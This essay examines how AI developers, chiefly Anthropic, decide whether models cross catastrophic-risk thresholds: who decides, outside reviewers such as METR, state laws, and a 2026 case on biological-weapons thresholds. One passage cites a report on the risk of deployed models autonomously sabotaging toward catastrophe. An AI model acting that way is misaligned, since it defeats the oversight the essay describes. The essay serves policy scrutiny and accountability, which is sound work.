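Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was below a threshold. Before releasing the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. They also had to seek comments from experts, but mainly to improve later assessments. They would "likely" ask for comments before a decision only if it involved "high-stakes issues."

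The same two people decide under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The two officers now tell the board and the Trust "promptly" after they approve the report. Trustees who doubted a finding could once object before the launch, but now they may hear of it too late. When the case relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, though, the board and the Trust must both approve.

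In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must now brief it regularly. The Trust can therefore get a second opinion on a doubtful finding but can't overturn the finding.

Anthropic's employees are a further check, since some of them ran the tests. At least 200 must receive the unredacted Risk Report (before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it). Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. However, a report of non-compliance needs a broken rule. In 2025, an employee who thought the evidence on a model was too weak could have cited the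 default to the higher tier, but version 3.4 of the policy has no equivalent.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. This gives OpenAI's directors a clearer power to overrule management than Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic's directors. That power helps only if the directors learn that the evidence was doubtful, and they usually learn about the evidence from the people who judged it sufficient.

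Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. Version 2.0 of its framework named three that might approve a response plan after an alert: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Under version 3.1, an internal governance body judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A single executive may find it harder to push a committee into a convenient answer, but no individual has to defend that answer in public.

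### Where the deciders have room to choose

A developer that decides whether its own models cross a threshold can also change the threshold's definition. Anthropic did so for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, two weeks before it released a model that came close to the threshold. Even when the definition stays the same, outsiders may not know exactly where the threshold is. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific weapons threshold. It kept a confidential list of the capabilities that worried it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

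Developers can also choose which tests count. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a page on a site that tracks changes in company policies, OpenAI generally judged the safety of GPT-5.5 Pro from the results for GPT-5.5. It tested the Pro setting separately only where it thought that setting could materially affect the risk. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but it means OpenAI decided whether to run separate tests based on its own guess about what they would show.

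Developers also choose how much doubt to tolerate when ruling a model out. In February 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4.6 as below its automated-research threshold while acknowledging that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out.

Finally, a company can revise its policy before having to apply it. Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge the models, also propose amendments to the policy. The board approves the amendments, and the Trust gives its views. Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post written from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, including key commitments, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

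A default-to-higher-tier clause restricts only how a company handles doubt about whether a model belongs in the higher tier. The company can still avoid that tier by raising the threshold, relying on an easier test or amending the policy. The clause is still worth having because those other routes usually leave a trace. Anyone can compare two versions of a definition, whereas a decision to accept more doubt is made in a meeting and may appear in public only as the word "unlikely".

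### Outside testers

Developers regularly bring in outside testers before a release. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, and METR tested Anthropic's June 2026 models for their ability to automate AI research. Anthropic reported that METR's results fit its own view that the models were still well below the level of its human engineers.

Outside testers can refute a developer's claim that an ability is ruled out by convincingly demonstrating that ability once. If they find nothing, they provide much weaker evidence that the claim is true, and they add little to the developer's own tests if they had the same tools and less time. The developer also decides whom to invite, what access to give them and how long they may work.

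METR has had unusually broad access to companies' models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. With this access, METR can notice when one company calls a capability absent that another, with similar results, treats as present. But the access depends on the companies' consent, and METR was assessing the danger of AI agents acting on their own, not auditing each company's decisions about tiers.

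### Reviewers of Risk Reports

A reviewer examines the company's argument instead of the model. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, before its policy required it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

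METR then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material it had: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) also published its original review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

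This is the clearest case of an outsider challenging the reasoning behind a favourable finding and apparently getting some of it rewritten. But METR's challenge came more than two months after the report, and METR had no power to change any decision Anthropic had based on the report. METR again went further than the company in its review of the August report, and Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in November.

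The current policy turns the experiment into a procedure with strict rules about who may review. The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They publish their disagreements and assess whether the redactions in the public version hide anything that matters to those disagreements.

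The timing of the review is weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days of receipt. The review can therefore arrive 37 days after the board gets the report, which the two officers have already approved. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and that it may later require this.

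Anthropic must commission a full review only when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, a term it defines solely by the automated-research threshold. A doubtful finding on biological weapons therefore never triggers a required review, however much Anthropic redacts. The Trust could ask for one, but it had not used that power by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

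Even for automated research, it is not certain that the duty applies. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that that particular model crosses the threshold, but the company based its November declaration on its overall rate of progress and said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. It could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model yet. However, its table of planned measures for the same threshold includes Risk Reports "subject to external review", without requiring that a particular model has crossed it. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and will show which reading Anthropic adopts.

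Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party review, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could flag a missing required report, but not a complete report, signed by the right people, that drew the wrong conclusion from weak tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle assess doubtful findings better than a reviewer who receives a finished document, because they could see which tests staff discarded, how scores changed as elicitation improved, and what staff said before they agreed on the final wording.

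Neither company has yet written the pledges into its safety framework. Anthropic's current policy predates them, and OpenAI had not published its rewritten framework by the start of December. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving closely resembles embedded evaluation, but it began about a month before the pledge. To give evaluators a written role, a company would have to decide whether they may publish a disagreement without its approval, and whether they will learn of a decision early enough for their objection to affect a release.

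### What the law can reach

Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Building on the companies' own documents makes the state laws quick to apply but limits their reach.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish their reasons for material changes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company would therefore risk a penalty if it said its model was below a threshold while believing otherwise, but probably not if it honestly accepted thin evidence.

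The law also may not cover the document that outsiders read most closely. Anthropic writes that it addresses the requirements of Senate Bill 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI addresses them in its Frontier Governance Framework. Someone who caught Anthropic breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would still have to show that it had also broken its compliance framework, or that the state should treat the policy as part of the framework the law requires.

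The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest thing to a public test of whether a company follows its framework, but it did not dispute a finding that a model was below a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody can have used it to challenge a past decision.

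Legislators can also require audits, the approach associated with Illinois's Senate Bill 315. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may question. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its framework, a "holistic judgment" will pass as long as someone made one. An auditor who could assess whether the evidence supported the finding would do what METR did in its review of the February report, but with the legal power to require documents.

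Governments can also intervene directly. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) recounts that the United States government had Anthropic's Fable model switched off in June 2026 and allowed it back about three weeks later. Such an intervention can stop a release regardless of what the company has concluded about its thresholds. But it is unpredictable and cannot replace a rule that specifies in advance how much evidence a company needs.

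### Six questions for a published finding

A reader with no access to the model can still learn a good deal from the documents by asking:

1. What evidence does the company name, and what result would have led it to the opposite finding?
2. How hard did the testers try to elicit the ability, and did they test a version without safeguards?
3. Is the threshold the same as it was when testing began? The policy's changelog usually answers this.
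4. Did anyone inside or outside the company disagree, and did the company publish the objection?
5. Who made the decision, and who learned of it before the release?
6. What must the company do as a result, and what would it have had to do if the finding had gone the other way?

### Known weapons and novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 findings on chemical and biological weapons are a good case for these questions because the company reached opposite answers on two thresholds for the same models. CB-1 covers known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel ones.

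Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, the August Risk Report rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. Anthropic repeated both findings for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again acknowledging some uncertainty about CB-2.

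Anthropic in practice applied the old default when it chose to "treat" a model as past CB-1, but it resolved doubt about CB-2 in the model's favour.

#### Evidence and elicitation

The contents list of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows several kinds of evidence, including sessions in which experts probed the model, trials comparing people with and without its help, and automated tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the September finding and concluded that the finding rested mostly on the human-run evaluations. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers could identify, a task in designing RNA sequences, appeared in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May. Anthropic had therefore released two more generations of its most capable models without publishing a newer automated test for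 this threshold.

Relying on experts makes sense here because the threshold is whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, and a specialist is well placed to tell. But there are few such people, and a small panel can't rule out much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six specialists work with the model and none thinks it could replace them. Even if the six are a random sample and judge correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of specialists it could replace is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). Readers also need to know in advance what the panel would have to report for Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed.

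Anthropic considered the model without its safeguards, so refusals should not explain the result. It is harder to compare Anthropic's elicitation with what the attacker in the definition of CB-2 could achieve. That attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could fine-tune a stolen copy of the model and connect it to laboratory software over many months. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to document its evaluations and other evidence but, unlike version 2.2, sets no standard for elicitation.

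#### The threshold moved

The finding is weakest on the third question. Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition on 26 May, two days before the Opus 4.8 card and 14 days before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model now had to be able to replace a leading specialist, whereas significant help to threat actors had previously been enough. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to meeting the old definition but does not meet the new one. The Next Web found the same gap in the August report, where Anthropic accepted that its models might give significant help without reaching the revised threshold.

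In Anthropic's defence, the old definition also required a greater scale of harm, so significant help alone might not have met it. The company said the revision was meant to track more closely the threat it was worried about. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presented the change in the Opus 4.8 system card as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The revision made little difference to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic judged no more advanced than its most capable existing model.

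The threshold changed from helping a team to replacing its most valuable member, which is still hard to accept as a "clarification". thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also considers the new threshold narrower. Anthropic probably had early results for Mythos 5 by late May, although nothing published shows that they prompted the change. It could have removed the suspicion that they did by reporting its June and August findings under both the old and new definitions.

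#### Dissent, deciders and consequences

Anthropic reported its uncertainty openly, which many companies do not do. The public can't see whether anyone on the staff thought the threshold had been crossed. The policy sends internal criticism to the two officers, the board and the Trust but does not require Anthropic to publish it, though the company did publish the internal review of its 2025 pilot report. The outside criticism came from people working with public material, such as MCNAIR and thezvi. The latter complains that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

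The policy is clear about who decided and fairly clear about the consequences. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed CB-2, it would have to extend its Level 3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share recommendations for detecting them with policymakers. None of this would have required Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. The case for a default rests on comparing the harm from each kind of error. By that reasoning, a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold should assume it has if the extra precautions are moderate.

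Companies also have to carry out the consequences their frameworks state. The Next Web, citing the August document, reports that Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began when Anthropic first applied the Level 3 safeguards, and it covered 133 million chats. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and fixed the problem. But according to the Benzinga story, Anthropic acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Outsiders learned of the lapse only because Anthropic disclosed it, four months after it ended.

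The finding on known weapons holds up well against the six questions, since a mistake there would only mean unnecessary filters. The finding on novel weapons is much weaker. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed strong evidence that Mythos 5 could not substantially help a state weapons programme. It could hardly have produced that evidence when it had just written of significant help to well-resourced attackers, so it would have had to apply the undefined Level 4 safeguards or rewrite the policy before the release.
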